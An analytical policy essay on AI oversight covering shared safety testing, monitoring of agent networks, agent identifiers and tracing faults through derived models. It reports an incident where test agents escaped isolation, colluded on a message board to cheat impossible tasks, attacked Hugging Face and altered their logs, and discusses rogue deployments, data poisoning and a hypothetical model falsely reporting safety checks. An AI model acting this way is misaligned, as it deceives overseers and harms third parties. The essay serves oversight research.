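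Hedden and Raghavan argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) that such worries are overstated. They point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one whether or not employers share an algorithm. Using a single algorithm could also make discrimination easier to find and correct, because everyone can see which ranking caused it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise finds no grave risk to overall welfare in one model of a hiring market.

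The argument about jobs doesn't apply to unsafe behaviour, because models don't have a fixed number of harmful answers to give. Hedden and Raghavan's point about detection is more relevant. Once an auditor finds a fault in a shared component, repairing it can help every model that uses the component. But the auditor has to test against an outside standard, because models with the same fault look normal when compared only with one another.

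Hedden and Raghavan accept that variety helps with gathering information. Several equally good algorithms can correct one another's mistakes, and they try out candidates whom a single algorithm would pass over. A single system combining them all could do just as well, though Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether building one would be practical. The evidence that variety protects training data is mixed. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) argues that it does, but Wang detected no benefit from drawing synthetic text from five models instead of one.

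Uniformity can be better if the shared behaviour is safe. If ten developers each build a grader with an independent 5% chance of a serious fault, the chance that at least one of their models is faulty is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With one shared grader, it is 5%. Ten separate graders are therefore worse against an attacker who wants help making a weapon, because the attacker can look for the weakest model. Separate graders are better for a hospital that uses a second model to catch the first one's mistakes, because a shared fault would leave it with no working check.

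A general requirement for variety among models would be a mistake. Regulators could require all developers to meet the same minimum standard for refusing dangerous requests, and ask for variety where one model checks another or where people need an alternative. In those cases, they should ask for measurements of how often the models fail together, because coming from different companies is poor evidence that models fail independently.

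### Who shares results now

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of testing each other's public models. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that the tests covered misuse, sabotage, self-preservation and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). No model seemed seriously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 was the most robust, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse. Anthropic wanted the exercise to help establish "production-ready best practices", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*.

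When developers test each other's models, it reduces the risk that a developer chooses only tests its own model will pass. But the exchange covered public models, so it gave no direct evidence about the unreleased models that often serve as teachers.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). They also gave METR non-public information, such as how they used the models internally. The report's main conclusion, given in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), is that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge.

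The public didn't see everything METR saw. According to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public one. METR states that the companies redacted nothing else important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report. METR also says on its home page that AI companies provide the access and tokens it uses for evaluations, so its work depends partly on their cooperation.

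Government institutes can test models without competing with the companies that make them. *The GPAI Code of Practice* (interface, 2025) describes an international network through which these institutes coordinate. In late 2024, the UK and US institutes published joint reports on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which they had tested before release. The reports described the tests and their results, but the institutes kept some test questions private.

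In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI in 2023, announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Members exchange this information privately, so outsiders can't tell whether a warning about B has reached the developers of C and D, especially if those developers aren't members.

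Some threats affect many developers at once, which makes sharing more valuable. In April 2026, an EU official urged AI companies to cooperate in detecting "LLM grooming", a covert way of manipulating chatbots' answers (Bertuzzi, 2026, *Cooperate to detect 'LLM grooming,' EU official tells AI companies*). One method is to pollute training data, and several companies could easily collect the same polluted pages.

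### Antitrust, secrecy and leaked tests

Competition law makes some companies cautious about safety talks. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support for slower AI development from the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). The suit concerns the pace of development, so it doesn't directly challenge sharing test results. But a shared result could lead several companies to delay similar models, and the plaintiffs might then call that coordination.

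AI companies disagree on whether they need antitrust protection to discuss safety with each other. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for these talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work does not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question on the issue in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

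Guidance could advise companies to send test results to an independent evaluator, leave out commercial plans such as prices and release dates, and each decide alone how to respond. This would probably lower the legal risk without an exemption, though only regulators or courts can say by how much.

Redaction is harder to solve, because a company may have good reasons to hide the evidence that outsiders need to check a conclusion. METR's statement about its redactions is a useful minimum. Other evaluators could copy it and also report how many models and tests the hidden evidence covers. A second evaluator bound to secrecy could check a sample of the hidden evidence.

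Publishing every prompt that made a model fail would be dangerous. Chang, Kuo and colleagues took the prompts that worked best against one model and tried them on others. The prompts worked 99% as well on a model with the same base and 92% as well on models trained on different data. A public list of one model's failures could therefore help attackers misuse other models. Developers could publish the types of failure and their rates, and send the exact prompts privately to regulators and the makers of related models.

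Shared tests can also leak into training data, which raises scores without making models safer. One protection is a canary string, a unique piece of text that test authors put in their files so that developers can find those files and remove them from training data. The Code of Practice lists respect for canary strings as one way to show that an evaluation is sound. It also forbids companies from storing or analysing an outside evaluator's test inputs and outputs without permission.

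These protections don't cover a leak through a teacher model. In the experiment by Mansurov and colleagues, some of a teacher's knowledge of test questions reached its student through answers to ordinary instructions. C's developer could truthfully say that it never trained C on a test, even though C benefited from B's exposure to it. Searching C's training data for the canary string would find nothing.

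Auditors should keep some prompts secret and replace them regularly. If a model passes 95% of the shared prompts but only 80% of equally difficult secret ones, someone has probably trained it or one of its teacher models on the shared set, and the auditor should rely on the lower score.

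## Monitoring networks of interacting agents

Shared test results describe models before companies connect them to one another. Once agents work together, an overseer also needs to know which agents are in contact and how that contact changes their behaviour. Companies can record most of this, but the records may be split across several companies, and storing everything would expose a lot about the people the agents work for. An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 is the most detailed example so far of what such records can reveal.

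### The OpenAI message board

OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks in which each agent has to break into a target program in a specified way. The company meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

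Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete in the intended way, and they began looking for ways to cheat. On the evening of 8 July, one of them set up a message board. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined it and sent over a thousand messages. Over the next two days, large groups worked together on ways to get passing scores on the impossible tasks.

Early on 11 July, an agent found a weakness in Hugging Face's systems, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to exploit it. They mainly hoped to learn how OpenAI scored the test. By that afternoon, about 60% of the messages and files on the board concerned the attack. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in this period quickly joined in. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group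 cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

That rate probably wouldn't hold in most other networks. About 95% of the agents ran on a single internal research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents had similar tasks and could all benefit from the same trick. One researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in some cases, so they may have treated requests on the board as instructions.

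The group was also more organised than simple contagion would suggest. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, about 10% of those on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to it. Activity fell sharply on 12 July, when many runs ended, including those of every coordinator the investigators had identified. The attack had also produced little of use by then, so the fall doesn't prove that removing the coordinators would have stopped the attack.

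Some agents ran experiments for the group that were likely to make them fail their own tasks. Individual test scores would not distinguish such an agent from any other that had failed, so an overseer could recognise the sacrifice only from the messages that led up to it.

### What the investigators could see

According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI invited the investigators for two days at the end of July and twice more in August, for a total of six days on site. The later visits mattered because the investigators at first had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A set chosen that way tends to leave out agents that used the board but didn't attack anyone. On the third visit they received 1,196 transcripts, selected by a search for agents that had used the board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts,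 all with the agents' raw reasoning.

To check how complete their collection was, the investigators took 100 random messages and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. Most transcripts had small gaps, and agents had exchanged some information outside the board. Agents had also altered parts of some records, so companies need to protect logs from the agents being logged.

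The investigators couldn't query the main model or search OpenAI's systems directly, so they had to ask for data. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. The investigators state that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in computing credits for the analysis, or roughly $300 per transcript, although the credits also paid for work on the message board. Few regulators could afford to examine every large agent network in this way.

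GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, did most of the reading because people couldn't get through so much text in six days. The investigators found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. They didn't notice it lying, but they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

The agreed questions left out how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how the behaviour arose in training, where OpenAI has said its agents had used unsanctioned message boards since May. The report therefore gives a good account of what the agents did, but it can't explain why they were able to keep using the board for days, which is probably what a regulator would most want to know.

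### What to record and who holds it

OpenAI ran all of these agents itself, so one company held nearly all the evidence. In an ordinary network, the agents may belong to several companies. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes what each party can see. The *deployer*, the company that runs an agent and offers it to users, can generally see everything the agent produces. It can also see the agent's inputs, but may choose not to store them, to respect users' privacy. A company that provides a tool, such as a flight-booking site, sees only the requests that reach its own service.

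| Record | Who holds it | What it reveals about spread | Cost to privacy and confidentiality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent's identity and operator | Deployer, and any platform where the agent is registered | Whether 100 accounts belong to 100 operators or one | Ties an agent's actions to a person or company |
| Underlying model and version | Deployer and the model's developer | Whether a behaviour stays within one model or crosses to others | Little for individuals, but shows competitors which supplier a company uses |
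| Messages | Deployers at both ends, and the platform in between | What passed between agents, and how the wording changed | High, since messages may quote customers or contain business plans |
| Writes to shared memory | Whoever hosts the memory | Which ideas outlast a session, and which agents could read them | High, because the text may stay there for months |
| Tool calls | Deployer, and each tool's provider for its own tool | Whether agents acted on an idea or only discussed it | High for purchases, searches or medical bookings |
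| Links between agents | Deployers and platforms, each for their own part | Routes of spread, and agents with unusually many contacts | Lower than for messages, but can reveal who does business with whom |

If B's agents work for one company and D's for another, each company has records of only its own agents' tool calls and can't see what the other's agents did after reading a message. An auditor tracing a behaviour from B's agents to D's needs records from both companies. Agents can also start other agents, and in 2024 Chan and colleagues wrote that nobody had a method for determining when this had happened. The record of links should therefore include which agent started which, as far as the deployer knows.

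Companies don't need to keep all records for the same length of time. They could store identities, model versions and links for a year, for example, but delete the text of messages after two weeks unless an alarm has gone off. Suppose a company has 2,000 agents that each send 50 messages a day. If alarms flag one message in a thousand, staff would open 100 of the 100,000 daily messages. However, the company might notice a slow change in behaviour only after deleting the messages that caused it.

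Data protection law also limits how much personal data companies may keep. In the UK, organisations may use only the personal data they need for a given purpose, and DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a paper by four UK regulators, applies this rule to agents. The rule would also apply to a company that stored its customers' conversations in case an auditor wanted them. The company could justify this more easily if it could say which fault each record helps to detect.

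### Agent identifiers and registries

*IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes identifying each running copy of a system, which it calls an *instance*, as well as the model behind it. Similarly, an aircraft's tail number identifies one aeroplane and can be used to look up its maintenance and incident history, while its model name covers hundreds. User accounts are too coarse for this because they only separate one user's activity from another's. If a customer runs 50 agents and one starts sending malicious messages, the account doesn't show which one.

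*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) describes an agent's ID as, at a minimum, a unique identifier for the instance. The ID could also link to safety documents or certificates. If a message from one of B's agents carried such an ID, the company running D's agents could report the exact sender, and B's operator could stop that agent without shutting down the other 49.

An ID is useful only if the recipient can trust it. The agents on OpenAI's message board chose their own names, often based on their tasks. The names helped investigators follow conversations, but any agent could have used another agent's name. The deployer should therefore issue and sign each ID, as developers can sign records of training. Even then, a malicious operator could leave the ID off unless platforms and tools rejected agents without one. Companies that responded to the UK regulators' call for views supported similar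 checks, known as "Know Your Agent", to verify an agent's identity, intent and permissions.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that attackers could use IDs to target agents and their users. An attacker who knew which websites an agent often visited could plant malicious instructions there. One remedy would be to give each agent a new public ID every day and let only the deployer link the IDs. An investigator could then trace the agent with the deployer's help, but strangers would find it much harder to build a profile of it.

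*A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions* (Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz, 2025) takes its model from shipping. Ships broadcast their position, speed and ownership, and the paper proposes making agents similarly visible through unique IDs, registries of models and central reporting of incidents. But a ship lasts for decades, while OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents for one set of tests, and many of their runs ended within days. A public register of every instance would be out of date almost at once and would reveal a lot about companies' work. It seems more practical to register the models and the companies that run large agent networks, and to require those companies to keep lists of instances that investigators can request.

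Chan and colleagues don't call for immediate adoption of identifiers or monitoring, partly because of the risks to privacy and of concentrating power. For instance, if a few large companies issued all the IDs that websites accepted, they could decide whose agents were able to do business online.

### Moltbook

Message records are hard to interpret without reliable identities, as Moltbook, the social network for agents, shows. In February 2026 the site listed more than 1.6 million registered agents, but researchers at the security company Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners behind them, an average of 94 agents each, as Fortune (2026) reported. Gal Nagli of Wiz found that a technically skilled person could pose as any agent on the site, and that nobody could verify whether an agent or a person had written a given post. If a thousand accounts praised the same idea, observers might therefore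 be unable to tell whether agents had influenced one another or one person had scripted the posts.

Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* that early studies took conversations on Moltbook as evidence that agents were learning from their peers. According to De Mooy, the analyst Jing Wang found instead that Moltbook was largely people operating at a massive scale through AI. The agents followed their initial prompts and underlying models and hardly influenced one another, and 93% of posts received no response.

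The 93% figure probably refers to comments that received no reply. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, studied the site's first three and a half days and found that agents readily commented on posts but rarely continued the conversation. At least one comment appeared on 94.6% of posts, but 93.5% of comments received no reply. Half of the first comments arrived within 24 seconds of the post.

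A lack of replies is weak evidence about influence, since an agent can read a post and change its behaviour without answering. Li, Li and Zhou (2026) provide better evidence in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* They looked at whether agents' posts changed in response to feedback and to the agents they interacted with, and found hardly any adaptation, a pattern they call "interaction without influence". This is consistent with the search by Papadopoulos and colleagues, who found few attempts to start a self-spreading idea on Moltbook and little sign of success.

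De Mooy accepts Wang's analysis but replies that a platform's design can cause harm even when agents barely influence each other. She cites a study in which models competing for engagement spread more disinformation, although they were instructed to be truthful. She also describes malicious agent personas that recruited other agents into cryptocurrency scams. These examples support her point, because testing each agent alone would probably have missed the problem. Her example of 1.5 million exposed access keys is weaker evidence, because any website can leak its users' keys, whether or not they are agents.

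She expects agents to influence each other more as they gain lasting memory, which she thinks Moltbook's agents lack. But Li and colleagues list these agents as already having individual memory. They attribute the agents' lack of consensus to the absence of *shared* memory, so giving each agent a longer private memory might not change much.

OpenAI's agents organised a joint attack within three days, even though there were far more agents on Moltbook. OpenAI's agents had a common goal, and each could use what the others discovered. Most Moltbook agents had no such reason to cooperate. An overseer with limited resources should therefore start with networks in which agents share goals, files and powerful permissions, even if those networks are much smaller than a public social network.

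### Warning signs in a network

Li and colleagues measured how quickly new phrases appeared on Moltbook:

birth rate on day *t* = phrases first seen on day *t* ÷ phrases in use on day *t*

The rate was high during the site's first burst of activity, then settled at a lower level that was still well above zero. New phrases are therefore normal, and a monitor needs to count how many different agents pick up each one. The formula also treats a phrase as "in use" from the day it first appears to the day it last appears, but the last day can only be identified later. A live monitor would need a substitute, such as counting phrases seen in the past week.

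To measure whether agents were starting to write about the same things, Li and colleagues converted each post into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then compared the average vectors of different days, and also compared individual posts. The daily averages soon became almost identical, while the posts themselves stayed quite different. A monitor that tracked only the average could have wrongly indicated agreement. It could also miss a small group of agents promoting the same goal, because a change in 1% of posts would hardly move the average. The monitor should therefore also measure similarity within groups of agents that are in close contact.

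Exact copies are easier to find. Holtz compared hashes of the messages and found that 34.1% were exact duplicates, and that seven templates made up 16.1% of all messages. Two companies could compare hashes in the same way without showing each other the text. Several of the most common templates advertised cryptocurrencies, so an alarm based on the number of copies would mostly catch spam. The number of separate operators behind the copies would be more informative.

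Sudden uptake of a tool or target may be the most useful sign, because it shows agents acting on an idea. Suppose about 10 of a company's 1,000 agents contact some outside service for the first time on a normal day. If they act independently, the daily number will usually be within 6 or 7 of that average. If 25 agents do so one day, someone should look into it. OpenAI's agents would have far exceeded such a threshold on 11 July, when hundreds turned to the same outside company within hours. A monitor can spot this from the agents' tool calls without seeing their messages.

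Agents can also change together for an innocent reason, such as a new instruction from their operator. To distinguish this from spread, an auditor can compare agents that read a message with similar agents that didn't. If 40 of 100 readers adopt its goal and only 5 of 100 non-readers do, the message probably had an effect. The two groups must have similar tasks because agents with impossible tasks were the most likely to find OpenAI's message board, and some of them would have tried to cheat without it. A company could get clearer evidence by delaying a random sample of messages for an hour and checking whether the behaviour appears later among the agents that receive them late.

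Alarms will also go off by chance. If a monitor tracks 10,000 phrases and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm per day, it will raise about ten false alarms daily. Staff could prioritise behaviours that trigger two different alarms, such as one for a new phrase followed by one for a new tool, and estimate the reproduction number for those.

### Naming a safety lead

A warning is useful only if someone is responsible for acting on it. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents in teams often leave safety to one another. In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients,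 28 had sepsis, so meeting the 95% target meant treating at least 27 of them. That would cost at least (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between the two goals.

Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. But on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. So a team's result on one task doesn't predict how a team running on the same model will do on another.

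The table shows the estimated effect of each change to the team on the sepsis task, across all five models.

| Change | Gain in share of sepsis cases caught, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Group chat for the whole team | 12.5 (not statistically significant) |
| Written safety specification | 15.2 |
| One programmer named as safety lead | 26.4 |
| Safety lead and written specification | 31.8 |
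| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 |

The safety lead had authority to change any part of the program, whoever had written it. On its own, this measure worked better with some models than others. Combined with a written specification, it brought the teams back to roughly single-agent results on the sepsis task with every model, though on the news task Opus 4.6 still fell eight points short. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. Raising the score can also cost money, since a program that treated everyone would catch every case but cost $4,000 per patient.

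The team's records help explain the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues checked whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Once they accounted for these three behaviours, the single agent's advantage fell from 24 points to 4. This explanation worked less well on the news task. Still, a company could easily monitor these behaviours, for example with an alert when no agent has tested the combined product since the last major change.

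All five models were Anthropic's, and two of the paper's four authors work there, so other companies should repeat the test on their own models. A safety lead probably wouldn't have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. The teams in the study neglected a goal they had been given, whereas OpenAI's agents knowingly worked together against their instructions, and a lead running on the same model might well have joined them. For networks with powerful permissions, a person should also have the authority and the means to stop all the agents at once.

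### What UK and EU regulators can do

The UK regulators' paper warns that harmful behaviour can arise in a network even if each agent appears benign, which makes the behaviour hard to detect and attribute. It recommends logging which agent did what, and says that a company is still responsible for obeying the law when its agents act autonomously. But the paper states that it isn't a guide to current or future policy.

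The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which published the paper, consists of four regulators whose authority depends on the kind of harm or the industry. The Competition and Markets Authority could investigate if shops' pricing agents colluded, and the Information Commissioner's Office could investigate if agents misused personal data. The Financial Conduct Authority supervises financial firms that use agents, while Ofcom could act if an agent counted as a search service under online safety law. None of the four is responsible for agent networks as such. If a behaviour spread from a bank's agents to a retailer's and then to a software company's, each regulator might see only part of it.

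Some companies told the DRCF that monitoring every step of agents' decisions is impractical, and suggested that oversight focus on outputs and outcomes. This would take fewer resources and may be enough for a small team doing routine work, but if behaviour is spreading, overseers could act too late. OpenAI's agents had been using their message board for more than two days before they broke into Hugging Face's systems, and for most of that time the messages would have been the clearest warning.

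After the summer's incidents, a UK regulator said only that it was monitoring developments, according to The Next Web's *UK regulator says it is watching rogue AI agents*. The UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, but through cooperation agreements with the companies. *DRCF*, a summary of the regulators' plans by the law firm Ashurst, mentions a forthcoming statutory code on AI and automated decisions from the Information Commissioner's Office. The code could influence enforcement, but its subject is narrower than the spread of behaviour between companies' agents.

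The EU has more direct powers over AI developers. Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz describe its Code of Practice as the first governance framework to acknowledge the risks of interactions between agents. The Next Web reports that the EU opened talks with OpenAI and Anthropic after the incidents. But the AI Office could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

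Those rules also apply to companies that place models on the EU market. About 95% of the agents in the OpenAI incident ran on a research model that the company says it never intended for production, so their provider's duties are less clear than for the agents on GPT-5.6 Sol. A platform like Moltbook, which hosts other people's agents, may have no duties as a model provider. De Mooy's criticism that current rules address one entity at a time therefore seems largely right for the EU, even though the Code mentions interactions between agents.

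Regulators could close part of this gap by requiring any company that runs or hosts a large agent network to keep the basic records and name someone who can shut the network down. The outside investigation at OpenAI depended on the company's invitation and on data it chose to share. A regulator that could order companies to preserve and hand over their logs could investigate without an invitation, and could combine records from several companies when a behaviour spread between them.

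## Tracing affected models and acting on what is found

Suppose an auditor finds that B, working as an agent, sometimes falsely tells its user that it has run a safety check. B's developer can start repairing B straight away, but C, D and models the auditor doesn't know about may have learned the same behaviour. Someone has to find out where the fault came from and which other models have it.

### The search from B

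A full response would have seven steps:

1. B's developer saves the weights, training data and logs before changing anything. It then writes a test that triggers the false reports and measures how often they occur under several system prompts.
2. It searches upwards for the source by running the test on A and on saved checkpoints of B.
3. It searches downwards, listing every model that someone made from B's weights or trained on B's outputs.
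4. It ranks those models by the chance that they have the fault and by how much people use them.
5. It notifies their developers and largest users, and sends them the test.
6. The developers retest their models and report the results, including passes.
7. They retrain, restrict or withdraw the models that fail.

The upward search can be quick if the developer kept enough checkpoints. If it has 64, and the fault stays once it appears, testing the middle one shows which half contains the first faulty checkpoint. Repeating this on the remaining half finds it in six tests. The developer can then examine the data, rewards and graders it was using at that point.

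What it finds there determines how far the downward search must go. If A already has the fault, every model built on A is suspect, including C, regardless of what C learned from B. If A does not have the fault and the cause is a grader that rewarded confident reports of finished work, every model trained with that grader is suspect, even if it shares no ancestor with B.

The ranking matters because nobody can test everything at once. The figures in this table are invented, but they show how a weak link can still be worth checking first.

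| Model | Link to B | Chance of the fault | Users | Chance × users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compressed copy of B | B's weights | 95% | 2,000 | 1,900 |
| Hobbyist's fine-tune of B | B's weights | 80% | 50 | 40 |
| C | Same base, B's outputs | 40% | 20,000 | 8,000 |
| D | B's outputs only | 10% | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |

The developer should also consider how much harm a failure could do. A model that 200 engineers use to check safety valves may need testing before one that 20,000 people use to draft emails.

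D comes first in this ranking, but it would be on the list only if someone knew that it had learned from B. Suppose D's developer trained on a public dataset that contained B's answers. D's public summary then needn't name B. B's developer can see which customers requested millions of answers, but not who later downloaded a copy of them. A distillation test might connect D to B, but an auditor would run it only if they already suspected D. The search therefore stops at C, and D's developer never hears about the fault, even though D has the most users.

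B's developer could partly make up for this by publishing a notice that describes the fault and includes the test, so that any developer can run the test without admitting where its data came from. It could also ask the hosts of datasets containing B's answers to display the notice. If D's users later report false safety checks, a regulator with both sets of reports might notice the resemblance and connect D's fault to B's.

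### What happened to 16,977 flagged models

Public warnings don't reliably stop people from using a faulty model. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, published in October 2026, followed 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security database had flagged for flaws such as hidden code or backdoors. It found 3,757 of them (22.1%) in the code of at least one project on GitHub, where programmers share software. In total, 5,040 projects mentioned a flagged model.

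Some of these references are harmless. The model that appeared most often, for example, is a tiny one that developers use to test software. The researchers therefore looked more closely at how projects load flagged models in some of the most common programming frameworks. They found 553 places where the code did not protect against the relevant flaw, either because it omitted or switched off a safeguard or because the loading function had none. None of the recurring code patterns they found checked where the model came from or whether anyone had altered it.

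The flagged models also had 419 fine-tuned derivatives and appeared in 1,239 applications hosted on Hugging Face. The true numbers are probably higher, because the researchers found derivatives through a base-model tag that many developers omit. Only 43 of the derivatives had been flagged themselves, but the rest aren't necessarily safe. For one widely used model with 24 derivatives, the scanner hadn't checked most of them, and only four had moved to a safer file format.

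These are security faults in model files, which are easier to handle than traits. A scanner can often find hidden code by reading the file, without prompting the model, and converting the weights to a safer format can remove the code. The false safety checks would remain after that conversion and might show up in a test only under certain prompts. Warnings about traits will probably reach fewer of the affected models than these warnings did.

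Ordinary software has a better system, in which tools such as Dependabot warn programmers when their project relies on a package with a known flaw. The study recommends similar machine-readable records for AI models, so that a warning about one model can appear on the pages of its derivatives. Warnings based only on the base-model tag would reach fine-tunes of B but miss C and D, whose tags would name the models they started from. The records would therefore also need a separate field for teacher models.

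### LAION-5B

An earlier case dates from December 2023, when the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material among the five billion samples in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train image generators. Cesarano and Monperrus note that Stable Diffusion and a long series of generators derived from it were built on the dataset, and that nobody could list them all.

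Removing such a dataset stops new downloads, but it doesn't change the models already trained on it. Retraining Stable Diffusion on clean data also would not have replaced the derivatives that other people had made from earlier versions. A complete recall would have needed a list of everyone who trained on the dataset and everyone who built on their models.

This material is illegal to hold or share, so the dataset had to be cleaned up whether or not it affected any model's behaviour. Someone would still have had to establish what each derived generator could produce. Answers from B that contain a trait, however, are usually legal to keep, so a regulator would have to justify recalling them by their effect on other models.

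### What regulators need to know about use

A list of related models doesn't show which ones matter. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) suggests data that governments could request from companies. The last column applies some of these suggestions to the fault in B.

| Information | Who usually holds it | Use after a fault |
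| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of users and volume of requests | The company that hosts the model | Ranking models by how many people they could affect |
| Use by industry and region | The company that hosts the model | Finding hospitals or power companies that rely on the model |
| Intended use | The application's developer | Separating safety checks from casual writing |
| Access to tools | The application's developer | Judging whether the model can act on its mistakes |

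Who has this information depends on who runs the model. If B's developer hosts B, the developer has most of the usage data. If a cloud company hosts an open-weight model for its customers, the cloud company has that data. Anyone with suitable hardware can also run an open-weight model privately, in which case no outside company sees the use.

Companies have reasons to resist these requests: data on usage by industry can show competitors where to find customers, and people expect their conversations with a model to stay private. But Stein and colleagues warn that promising companies full confidentiality can create conflicts between commercial interests and public safety. Tracing a fault requires much less data than a regular feed of conversations. Hosts could keep a current list of which business customers run which model versions, with a contact for each, and hand over the relevant part when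 a regulator is investigating a fault.

### What developers could be asked to do

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) considers how to divide responsibility between the original ("upstream") developer of a model and the "downstream" developers who modify it. Downstream developers could be required to register, update the model's documentation, test their version and report incidents to the upstream developer. Upstream developers could be required to share information about the model's limits, watch for prohibited modifications and revoke the access of customers who make them.

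A downstream developer may not know enough about the original model to find a fault in it, and an upstream developer can't foresee every modification. Rules for downstream developers would also cover a very large number of small companies and individuals, some of whom might ignore the rules or give up development. Williams and colleagues therefore favour voluntary guidance for both groups and legal duties for upstream developers. If these prove insufficient, they favour adding targeted duties for downstream developers.

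A duty to report incidents upstream would be especially useful for tracing, because the developer of a fine-tune might notice the false safety checks before B's developer does. But D's developer modified a different company's model, so it would report to that company and not to B's developer. To cover traits, the duty should include reporting to the developers of models whose outputs were used in training, as well as those whose weights were modified.

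The demands on small developers could still be modest. They could be required only to keep a working contact address and a record of their base models and teachers, and to run a test supplied by someone else within two weeks of receiving a notice. Most of the work would then fall to B's developer, which would have to write a test that works on other models.

### The EU's rules on serious incidents

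EU law has two routes for reporting serious AI incidents. Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, report to national authorities under Article 73 of the AI Act, while providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk report to the AI Office under Article 55. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains only the first route. The Code of Practice sets the deadlines for the second, and *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, summarises them.

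| Event | High-risk systems | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

Article 73 sets a two-day reporting deadline for a serious incident that is also a "widespread infringement", which broadly means one that harms people's shared interests in several EU countries.

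Both routes apply only once harm has occurred. If an auditor finds the false safety checks before anyone gets hurt, neither route would require B's developer to report them, because a fault that has harmed no one is not a serious incident. A warning to C's and D's developers would do the most good at this point. The Code does call for reporting patterns such as near misses, but only where they seem connected to a serious incident that the provider is already reporting.

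The reports would help more with the upward search than the downward one. Under the Code, a provider must describe the chain of events and the root cause, update the AI Office every four weeks, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The required contents listed in act legal's summary don't include the model's derivatives or students. Adding them would be a small change, since the provider has to investigate the model anyway.

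Article 73 also requires a provider to tell the authorities before it alters a system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. The Commission's draft gives overwriting training data and modifying log files as examples. A developer that quickly retrained B could otherwise destroy the only record of how the fault arose.

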